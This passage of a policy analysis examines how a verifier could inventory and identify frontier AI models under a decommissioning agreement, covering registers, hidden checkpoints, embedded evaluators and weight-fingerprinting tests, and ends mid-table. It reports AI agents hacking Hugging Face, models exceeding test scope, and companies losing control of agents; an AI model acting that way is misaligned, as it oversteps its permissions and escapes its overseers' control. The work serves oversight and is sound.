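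The IRA probably would not have given up any weapons for the commission to count without secrecy and legal protection. It regarded a public handover as surrender and refused to allow photographs. British law barred the police from running forensic tests on the weapons or using them as evidence, so a member who gave up a rifle didn't risk a murder charge based on it.

Secrecy also undermined public confidence for years. In October 2003 the IRA disposed of a large quantity of arms, but de Chastelain couldn't give details, and the unionist leader David Trimble halted a political deal the same day because he had nothing to show his voters. Another deal failed in December 2004, largely over whether the disposal of arms would be photographed. A Catholic priest and a Methodist minister witnessed the final disposal in 2005 and vouched for it, but Ian Paisley, by then the leading unionist, objected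 that the IRA had approved them. He didn't enter government with the IRA's political allies until May 2007. The commission closed in 2011 without publishing the inventory.

Confidentiality has caused much less trouble in laboratory surveys. CDC's *Taking the Survey* promises American laboratories that their answers about poliovirus are confidential and that officials may report only national figures to the committee that certifies eradication. Fournié and colleagues also kept their survey data confidential. Few people outside those laboratories had a stake in any one answer, whereas unionists had been the IRA's enemies for decades and had to take the commission's word about the IRA's weapons.

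AI developers will want secrecy as well, because a list of unreleased models would reveal their plans. Their rivals will be as suspicious as Paisley was. A verifier could publish totals and explain how it checked them while keeping individual entries private. It could also let the rivals choose some of the witnesses, who would be bound to secrecy, which would answer Paisley's 2005 objection.

### Who goes first

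Nepal's two armies locked up their weapons within weeks of each other. The government's army agreed to store as many weapons as the Maoists had, and UN teams bar-coded each one, as The Himalayan Times' *UNMIN completes NA weapons registration* reports. The Maoists could therefore see that they weren't disarming alone. But the government's army was much larger and kept most of its weapons, so storing the same number was a smaller sacrifice for it.

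In Northern Ireland, the main loyalist groups, which had fought the IRA, did not disarm until 2009 and 2010. They acted then partly because the legal protection for people handing in weapons was due to end in February 2010. A penalty-free period for correcting AI declarations would also need a firm end date to prompt holders to act.

Small matched steps can limit what each party risks. Suppose two companies each have ten models to withdraw. If one withdraws all ten first and the other then backs out, the first is ten models behind. If they take turns withdrawing one at a time, neither is ever more than one behind. But a company's best model may be worth more than its other nine together, which gives the company a strong incentive to leave that model until last and back out before withdrawing it. The companies would do better to withdraw their best models first and on the same day, with the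 verifier present at both withdrawals.

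## Registers of AI models that laws already require

Several governments already require AI companies to file information about what they build, and a verifier would probably start with those files. EU law requires a register of models, China keeps one of services, and New York has just opened one for developers. An agreement would need a count of sets of weights and their copies, which none of these registers provides. The company described earlier, which sells one product but holds 36 sets of weights in 108 copies, would probably appear once in each register.

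### The European Union: models

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that a training run of this size costs tens of millions of euros. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 7 million chip-hours.

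The company that puts the model on the EU market must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. The deadline can fall well before training ends. The trillion-parameter model described earlier needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 35 days, so it would pass 10²⁵ on the third day, and the notice would be due about halfway through the run.

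The company must also keep technical documentation, including the model's size, its design and the computation used to train it, and the AI Office can demand to see it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so some older models may be missing from the Commission's files.

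The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The Commission does not appear to have published this list by early December 2026, and there is no public count of notifications. IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025) reports that the Commission published the names of the companies that had signed its voluntary code of practice, but that list does not name models.

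Even a complete EU list would omit much of what a company holds. The Act covers models on the EU market. It generally excludes a model used only for a company's internal processes, unless those processes are essential to something the company sells or affect people's rights. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also treat anything a company does to its own model after the main training run begins as part of that model's life, so the thirty checkpoints, the compressed version and the four customer versions in the earlier example would share one entry.

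The guidelines apply a different test when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than about a third of the computation that went into the original. For the trillion-parameter model, a third is

1.2 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3 = 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is four times the amount that makes a model notifiable when a company trains it from scratch. On this test, a company could spend 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP making someone else's model much better at attacking computer systems and still not have a new model to report. The rule spares thousands of small businesses that adjust a model for their own use, which is a sensible aim for a market regulator. A verifier would care more about what the modified model can do than about how much computation the change took.

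### China: services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules have no computation threshold. The filing includes the sources of the training data and the methods for blocking forbidden content. The regulator can order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service.

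The regulator publishes the names of the services that have completed the process and the companies behind them. It had listed 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and has added more since. A company that only connects its app to a model already on file can use a simpler registration with the regulator's provincial office.

The list is long, but it can include a bank's customer-service chatbot as well as a leading laboratory's main product, so a verifier could learn little about frontier models from its length. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory could keep its best model for its own staff, or sell it only abroad, without filing anything. A verifier could still use the list to decide which Chinese companies to approach first.

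### California, New York and Illinois: developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases such a model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require developers to register, so a verifier would have to build a list of released models from the developers' websites.

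New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports and adds registration, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state opened its portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among these developers. The register can't have many entries yet, and no list of registrants seems to have appeared by early December.

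Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended act, a developer must register its names, its addresses, its main owners and three people to contact. It doesn't have to list its models unless the state adds that requirement. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change materially or a frontier model changes hands. The state will publish the names of the developers that have filed. A developer that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. A developer that doesn't publish or send the other required documents can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

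The law lets the new office that runs the register decide what else the statement must contain and consider further reporting requirements. The office could probably add a list of models without going back to the legislature, though a developer might challenge that in court. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

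The version of New York's act signed in December 2025 would have covered more derivatives. It applied to models made by knowledge distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) if the computing cost exceeded $5 million, according to JD Supra. The amendments of March 2026 dropped that clause, so a distilled model now counts only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts Hochul's complaint that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

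The amended act also does little to reveal missing copies. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. California applies the same condition, with a deadline of 15 days. In either state, a theft that injured nobody would not by itself require a report.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the Illinois law's requirements as similar to California's, with independent safety compliance audits added. Auditors might come across a company's unreleased models, though they would be checking safety procedures rather than searching for models.

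### Washington: a rule that ended and a bill that hasn't passed

The United States briefly had a federal rule that came closer to what a verifier would want. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful general-purpose models. Until the department set its own definition, the rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their training plans, their safety-test results, and who owned and possessed the weights. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

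The order therefore applied to models before release and required companies to report on the weights themselves. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to collect the reports every quarter, including on work planned for the following six months, but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The companies' reports were confidential, and the government published no count of them.

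His administration has since preferred a voluntary scheme. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework under which developers would disclose frontier models and let the government review them before release. An official said the framework was complete by 1 August. Six days later, the advocacy group Protect Democracy was still requesting the text under freedom-of-information law (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026).

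In July 2026, members of both parties introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill for mandatory rules. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The bill sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification by the developer. As of early December, there was no sign that it had moved beyond introduction.

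Its register would closely resemble New York's. A large developer would file a statement of its names, addresses, owners and contacts with the Commerce Department every year, and would pay $10,000 for each day without a valid one. A developer counts as large only if it has both revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over the previous three years, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on training and sold nothing would not have to register. It would still have to publish a report when it released a frontier model, but not if it kept the model to itself.

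Other parts of the bill would help a verifier more. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would be a reportable incident, even if no one was hurt. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation and give it access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed. The organisation would judge whether the developer managed catastrophic risks well enough, including those from internal use, and report to the government at least every six months. It would almost certainly have to learn which powerful models the developer was using, so if Congress asked it to list them, that would take little extra work.

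### The case for a minimal register

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) argued for registering the models themselves, because governments knew only what developers chose to tell them. It proposed that developers confidentially report the size, training methods, training data and known capabilities of every model near or above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The weights would stay with the developer. It would be illegal to release an unregistered model that met the threshold, or to use its services.

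That ban is the cleverest part of the proposal because it gives customers a reason to check that a model is registered. A bank that wanted to use a new model would ask for proof of registration, so the government wouldn't need an inspector at every developer. But this check doesn't work when a company uses its best model only to build the next one, because that model has no customers.

*AI Model Registries* (2024), by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues including Hadfield, develops the idea in more detail. It proposes a register without licences or mandatory safety standards, which would mostly collect facts that developers already have. Each entry would include the number of parameters, the computation used in training and afterwards, the kind of hardware, the security measures and any test results. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year, and those that didn't comply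 would be fined a percentage of their turnover.

The register's designers kept it minimal to limit the burden on developers, and argued that having one at all would bring oversight of AI closer to that of other industries. A form about a handful of models looks light next to the rules for chemicals and germs. The EU requires companies to register any chemical they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, and to provide safety data. American laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs must report which ones they have and who has access to them, and inspectors check this information.

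Two of the ways the proposal limits reporting would make verification harder. The proposal groups models into families and lets developers keep information up to date for only the most capable in each respect, and it requires registration before public release, not before training or internal use. A developer could comply fully without reporting a late checkpoint or a model that only its staff used. McKernon and colleagues designed the proposal for ordinary regulation, where these limits are reasonable, but under a decommissioning agreement the unreported versions could be the ones that survive.

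Another objection is that a register could expose developers' secrets. A public register would show competitors how a model was made, while a confidential one would hold every leading developer's plans in one place, where spies could steal them. Hadfield and colleagues chose a confidential register with high security, partly in response to the EU's draft law, which would then have put details of each model in a public database. Keeping the weights out of the register limits the damage from a break-in, but a thief would still learn which company had the most capable model, and some developers might write vague entries to avoid revealing this.

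### Thresholds that go out of date

All these thresholds measure computation because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can check it roughly against the chips. Its link to capability weakens as training methods improve. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability halves every year. The time until a model as capable as the trillion-parameter one needs only the threshold amount T is

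t = log₂(1.2 × 10²⁶/T) years

This gives about 0.26 years, or three months, for the American threshold of 10²⁶ and about 3.6 years for the EU's 10²⁵. An equally capable model could therefore fall outside the American rules almost at once, and a developer that had agreed to stop at 10²⁶ could keep improving its models below that threshold.

Regulators also worry that a fixed threshold will cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, more companies train above it, and the register fills up with models that no longer stand out. The EU AI Act lets the Commission adjust its threshold, and Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces the Act's advice to supplement the threshold with capability tests. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it, even though they would have to consider improvements in algorithms. That would protect companies from creeping regulation, but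 capable models could go unregistered. Under a pause agreement, officials would need the power to lower the threshold.

### What the registers cover

The table compares what a verifier would learn from each scheme. The third column covers both states and the FRONTIER Act, whose register works much like theirs.

| | EU AI Act | China's service filing | California, New York and the FRONTIER Act | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 2024 registry proposal |
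|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal models | Mostly outside unless they support a product | No | Risk summaries, but no list of models | Yes, above the threshold | Not before public release |
| Checkpoints | Share the finished model's entry | No | No | No separate entry | No separate entry |
| Derivatives | New model if another company adds over a third of the computation | Simpler filing for apps using a model on file | Developer reports substantially modified versions it releases | Only above the threshold | Grouped into families |
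| Copies and their locations | No | No | No | Who possessed the weights, but not each copy | No |
| Retired models | No duty to say whether the weights remain | No | No duty to say whether the weights remain | Arguably, while the company held the weights | Entry updated twice a year |
| Open weights | Original release, but not later downloads | Only public services that use them | Original release, but not later downloads | Original developer only | Records whether the model is open |

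The row on copies is nearly empty because ordinary regulation has little need for that information. If a released model turns out to be dangerous, a regulator wants to know who is responsible for it and who is using it, and stored backups don't affect either. Copies of open-weight models are even harder to track because anyone can download them. New York's law counts releasing open weights as deployment, because its definition includes giving other people a model to copy. But someone who then downloads the model and trains it a little further isn't a frontier developer, because that person hasn't used 10²⁶ operations.

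On its first day, a verifier could collect the public reports on released models, China's list of services, any notices the Commission has received and, from January, the names of New York's large developers. Agreement between these sources would be weak evidence that they are accurate, because each company supplies its own information for all of them. A contradiction would be a useful lead, for instance if a company reported a model to one government but left it out of its declaration to the verifier.

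The verifier might not get the confidential files. New York's office is allowed to pass incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities", but an international verifier might not count as one. Even American states don't routinely share these files with each other, although Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that they could use an existing platform for financial regulators. The simplest remedy is for each developer joining the agreement to sign a consent that lets every regulator hand over what the developer has already filed.

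## What developers hold beyond their released models

No regulator has a complete list of what an AI developer holds, but developers have disclosed models and checkpoints that no customer could use and that a list of products would leave out. They usually did so while explaining an accident, a test or a research result, so nobody can compile an inventory from these disclosures.

### Models without a product name

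In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Amodei cited the attack in his case for slower progress. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model on hacking tasks. OpenAI later restricted access to the research model involved, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. A restricted model still exists, so a verifier would have to keep it on the register and record who could run it.

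Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI, says that the company took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. During that week, OpenAI could have declared in good faith, but incorrectly, that the unreleased model had stayed inside its test environment.

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. The models in Anthropic's July disclosure were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A verifier could look for the first two names in Anthropic's declaration, but the internal model might be one the verifier had already counted under another name or one it didn't know existed.

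The perplexity figures that OpenAI published in November pose the same problem. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that they include the company's next internal model. An internal model may go on sale a few months later under a product name, so anyone adding up such mentions could count one model twice and still miss another.

The perplexity figures are for base models, the models a developer has at the end of pretraining. The developer then trains a base model further to make a product, and can make several products from the same base model. A company that wanted to restart quickly after a pause might therefore value a base model more than any product made from it, but customers may never see the base model.

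### Shelved and retired models

OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it hadn't stayed within the scope of its tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The company has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Its list of products would look the same whether it had kept GPT-6.1 for research, trained the same base model again to make the successor, or deleted every file.

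"Retired" is also ambiguous, because a retired model may still be sold or stored. In April 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT but kept offering it through its API, which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software. A list compiled from ChatGPT's menu would have left out a model that paying customers could still use. Removing a model from the API as well ends sales but doesn't delete the weights, and Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of the models it releases. OpenAI's perplexity figures go back to GPT-4, so in November 2026 the company still had either its old base models or its old measurements of them.

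A declaration that calls a model "retired" should therefore also state whether staff can still run it and whether any files remain.

### One name, several versions

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked some of the usual safeguards. Anthropic also lets cyber evaluators and some early-access partners use models with reduced safeguards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In August, OpenAI (2026) described similar arrangements after two outside testers reported models going beyond the limits of their tests.

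Whether such a version is a separate model depends on how the safeguards work. Anthropic's public models run with classifiers, which check inputs and outputs and block prohibited requests. Switching off a separate classifier leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the register needs only one entry. If the developer trains the model to refuse less often, that training produces a second set of weights, and the register needs two entries. In both cases the verifier should screen the model without the classifier, because anyone who obtains the weights can run them without it.

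Outside testers sometimes get unfinished versions of models too. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers had received early checkpoints of o3, one of its reasoning models, as well as the final launch candidates.

Disclosures like this show that checkpoints exist but don't show how many a frontier developer keeps. Open research gives some idea of the possible scale. In 2023 EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 small models in its Pythia project, or

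16 × 154 = 2,464 sets of weights

EleutherAI kept them so that researchers could study how models learn, and a company might keep far fewer.

Storage costs give a developer a reason to delete some checkpoints. To resume training after a fault, it has to save more than the weights, because common training methods also keep running averages for every parameter. In one common setup, a full save takes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for the trillion-parameter model described earlier. Saving every hour for 35 days would take

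35 × 24 × 14 TB = 11,760 TB

or nearly 12 petabytes. A developer would probably delete most of that. But keeping just the weights from one save a day would take 35 × 2 = 70 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives, so it would have little reason to delete those. The verifier could compare the declaration with the developer's rules on keeping checkpoints and its logs of what it saved and deleted.

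### Copies in other hands

Most outsiders who use a model never receive its weights, and evaluators can work without them too. METR accessed GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's API. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement in which its evaluators work at OpenAI on devices the company provides.

Copies held by cloud companies are harder to verify. OpenAI has arranged for Oracle's customers to spend their cloud credits on its models, but a verifier can't tell from an Oracle bill whose machines store the weights. A developer can run a model on its own servers, rent servers from a cloud company, or license the cloud company to run the model itself. In the last two cases, the weights are on the cloud company's disks and may also be in its backups. The verifier would need a declaration from the cloud company to compare with the developer's.

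Developers have also lost control of copies that they sent out. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Mistral, a French developer, acknowledged that it was a compressed version of an old model Mistral had made by further training Meta's Llama 2, and that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. A search of Mistral's own computers would have missed the customer's copy even if it found the original.

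Other developers publish weights deliberately, as OpenAI did in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, which can run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A verifier can easily register a model like this, because everyone knows it exists and can obtain a copy to test, but nobody can recall it. If Hugging Face stopped offering the file and cloud companies refused to run it, the model would be less convenient to use. People who had already downloaded it would still have their copies and could train them further without telling anyone.

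An agreement can't decommission an open-weight model, however good the agreement's register is. It could still restrain large companies from running one, because a verifier can identify and inspect those companies. Governments that want to be able to withdraw a future model have to prevent the release of its weights.

### How unlisted models come to light

Accidents have revealed unannounced models, but often late. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. OpenAI published a new framework for disclosing incidents in September and promised to err on the side of transparency. Incident reports would still not cover unreleased models that cause no incidents.

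System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, are more regular. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, summarises the card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which discloses that OpenAI had been using the model internally. The card also calls it OpenAI's first *externally released* model to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. This wording leaves open whether an internal model met the threshold earlier, which a verifier could ask OpenAI. But developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, so the cards can't reveal models that are never released.

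Lawsuits can force a company to reveal more than it wants to, although slowly. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to NPR, the state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher figure than the company had made public. Because a single model could have caused dozens of these incidents, the figure can't be used to estimate how many models OpenAI holds.

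California also had trouble getting details from OpenAI. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general, and no court has tested the allegations. A verifier shouldn't rely on litigation to find models it doesn't know about, since even a state with subpoena powers can spend months arguing about known incidents.

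Employees may be a better source, because training a frontier model takes many people and some of them will know its internal code name. Suppose that 50 people know about a hidden model, and that each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

If only five people know, the chance that at least one of them reports it falls to about 10%. Whistleblowing is therefore more likely to expose a secret training run than a spare copy two engineers put on a drive, and it can't expose a copy that everyone has forgotten. People's decisions about whether to report also won't really be independent, because colleagues watch what happens to the first person who speaks up.

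Recent events at OpenAI may have made that harder. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that the company fired three safety researchers closely involved in an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason was that they had improperly shared information with outside safety researchers. Whether or not OpenAI was right, other employees could reasonably conclude that talking to outsiders is risky. California also accuses the company of discouraging staff from speaking up about safety.

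Existing law only partly protects whistleblowers. California's SB 53 covers certain employees who report serious dangers, mainly those whose job is to manage the gravest risks. An engineer who noticed that a checkpoint was missing from a declaration might not qualify. An agreement would have to protect anyone who reported an omission to the verifier, including contractors and cloud company staff, even if the missing model had caused no harm.

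### What embedded evaluators can see

Embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer, could come across unlisted models before an accident or a leak reveals them. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised such evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Evaluator | Main task | Models it can examine |
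|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control | Selected released and unreleased models, and selected training checkpoints |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Models in training, with "deep access" that the company hasn't defined |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in training | Relevant checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
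| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | "A handful" of models, at least one of them internal-only |

None of these assignments covers OpenAI's whole inventory. Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that these limits might prevent Apollo from answering even its own questions. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

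The evaluators also have little access to OpenAI's internal messages and employees, which might reveal a forgotten or hidden model. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

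This criticism is fair if the test is Altman's promise, but OpenAI didn't hire these groups to count its models, and the work they agreed to do doesn't require a full list. Even in the narrower inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, the three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of them said the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details. A team checking an inventory would need more time and more reliable search tools.

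Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators before OpenAI did, and Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with them. That doesn't establish that the evaluators can see every model Anthropic holds. To confirm that they had seen every model, evaluators at either company would need to search storage systems and training records themselves.

Evaluators would also need permission to report what they found. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, although it will give its full findings to the board safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. An evaluator who learned of an undeclared model in conversation with an employee might therefore be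 unable to name it in public. A pause agreement could solve this by giving evaluators the right to tell the verifier in confidence without the developer's approval.

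## Tests for telling which model a set of weights is

A verifier needs to tie each register entry to the model's weights to find out whether an unfamiliar "internal model" is already registered under another name. Ideally, the link would survive compression and further training, and the developer wouldn't have to hand over a copy of the weights.

### A hash for each file

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from an entire file. SHA-256, a widely used version, reads the file in blocks of 512 bits and mixes each block into a running value of 256 bits. The final value is the hash. The two-terabyte model described earlier has about 31 billion blocks, but its hash fits on one line of text.

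If the developer changes a single number, the mixing changes about half of the hash's 256 bits, so the hash of a barely altered model is no more similar to the original hash than an unrelated file's would be. A developer would have to try about 2¹²⁸, or 3 × 10³⁸, files to find two with the same hash, which is far beyond any computer. If the verifier recalculates the hash and gets the registered value, it can therefore be practically certain that it has the exact file the developer declared.

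The developer can disclose the hash without giving away the model, because 256 bits can't contain 16 trillion bits of weights and nobody knows how to work backwards from a hash to the weights. The developer could file its hashes on the day an agreement starts and show the files months later, and the verifier would know that the files hadn't been swapped.

Harmless changes also alter the hash, such as saving the same numbers in another format, so an agreement would have to fix the format. More seriously, a hash doesn't show what kind of model the file contains. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that nobody can repeat a training run bit for bit, so a matching hash isn't evidence that the stated procedure produced the checkpoint. A developer could file the hash of a weak model under a strong model's name and the hash would match at every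 inspection, so the verifier also has to run the model.

### Comparing two sets of weights

A compressed copy of a model has nearly the same abilities but a different hash, so comparing hashes won't identify it. If the verifier can read the weights of both the original and the suspected copy, it can measure how similar they are. Training starts from random numbers, and traces of that starting point remain even after long further training, so similar weights suggest a shared origin.

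*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) bases a statistical test on this. A layer of a language model has thousands of units, each with its own row of weights. The test compares every row in one model with every row in the other and finds the best one-to-one pairing. In related models, the first unit tends to pair with the first and the second with the second, because both models inherited the same order, while the units of unrelated models pair up in random order. The correlation between the two orders gives a p-value, which is the probability that unrelated models would line up at least this well by chance.

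Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2. Twelve were versions of Llama 2 with further training, and nine came from independent training runs. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, and all 69 had extremely small p-values. The test still linked Llemma to Llama 2 after further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in Llama 2's original training. It also confirmed that Miqu, the model leaked by a customer's employee, came from Llama 2.

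The p-values need to be small because a register involves so many comparisons. A register of 300 models has

300 × 299/2 = 44,850 pairs

If the verifier called two models related whenever the p-value fell below 1%, it would expect nearly 450 false matches. With a cut-off of one in a million, the chance of even one false match would be about 4%.

This test requires models with the same architecture, and deliberate disguise can defeat it. Zhu and colleagues devised a second test that works on models with different architectures and despite the disguises they tried. Its scores for 141 unrelated pairs were distributed as p-values should be for unrelated models, while the scores for every related pair were close to zero, even after they had retrained whole layers from scratch. It also showed which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. But 141 pairs are too few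 to show how often unrelated models would get a one-in-a-million score, so a verifier that finds a match should ask for training records before it accuses anyone.

*SELF* (2025) reports similar success with a different measure. Six further-trained versions of Llama 2 7B were all within a distance of 13 from the original, well below the cut-off of 24. Two earlier measures missed some of these versions.

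Weight comparisons are better at recognising families than individual models. Many models that handle both images and text are built around the same language model, and *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that methods designed for text models are much worse at identifying them. A verifier could have the same trouble distinguishing two companies' models if both were built on the same open-weight model.

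### Rebuilding a family tree

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, use the weights of every model in a collection to work out which model came from which. Their method measures the distance between each pair of models and groups close ones into families. Within a family, a short distance suggests a parent and child. The method infers which is the parent from how common extreme values are among the weights, because they become more common during broad early training and rarer during later specialised training. A standard algorithm then finds the tree that best fits the distances and the likely parent-child directions.

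Horwitz and colleagues tested this on more than 500 models, nearly all of them image models. They counted a link as correct only if it joined the right two models in the right direction. In collections of 105 models from five families, they sorted every model into the right family. They recovered 94% of the links when further training had changed all the weights, and at least 96% when it had used LoRA, a method that needs less computing and makes a more limited change. With a mixture of the two, accuracy was 90% within each family and 83% for the whole collection. Random guessing would have scored about 5%.

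The researchers gave the method the number of families and the kind of training each model had gone through, facts that a verifier would first have to check. The method also assumes that every model has one parent, so it can't yet handle merged models.

A family tree might also suggest that a model is missing from the register. Suppose that a developer trains a declared base model further, leaves the result off the register, and then makes two declared products from it. If the hidden stage moved the weights by 3 units, each later stage moved them by 1, and all these movements were at right angles, then the distances would be

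product to base = √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2

product to product = √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4

Two products made separately from the base would be further from each other than from the base. Here they are much closer to each other, which suggests that both came from an intermediate model, and the verifier should ask what it was. It might be an old checkpoint that the developer deleted in good faith. Horwitz and colleagues didn't test their method for this purpose.

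### Watermarks in the weights

A developer can also mark a model before sending it out. In one common scheme, a secret key selects a quarter of the vocabulary at each point in a text, and the developer trains the model to favour the selected words slightly. Ordinary text of 200 words would contain about 50 selected words, with a standard deviation of about six, so a text with 80 almost certainly came from the marked model. The verifier needs only the text and the key. Another scheme, GaussMark, makes small random changes to some of the weights, and the verifier needs a copy of the model to detect them.

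Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, watermarked Llama 2 7B and then changed it in ways ordinary users do. *MarkTune* (2025) reports some of the same trials for a newer watermark. The table gives the share of watermarked texts that each detector detected.

| Change to the model | Favoured words (Gloaguen and colleagues) | GaussMark (Gloaguen and colleagues) | *MarkTune* |
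|---|---|---|---|
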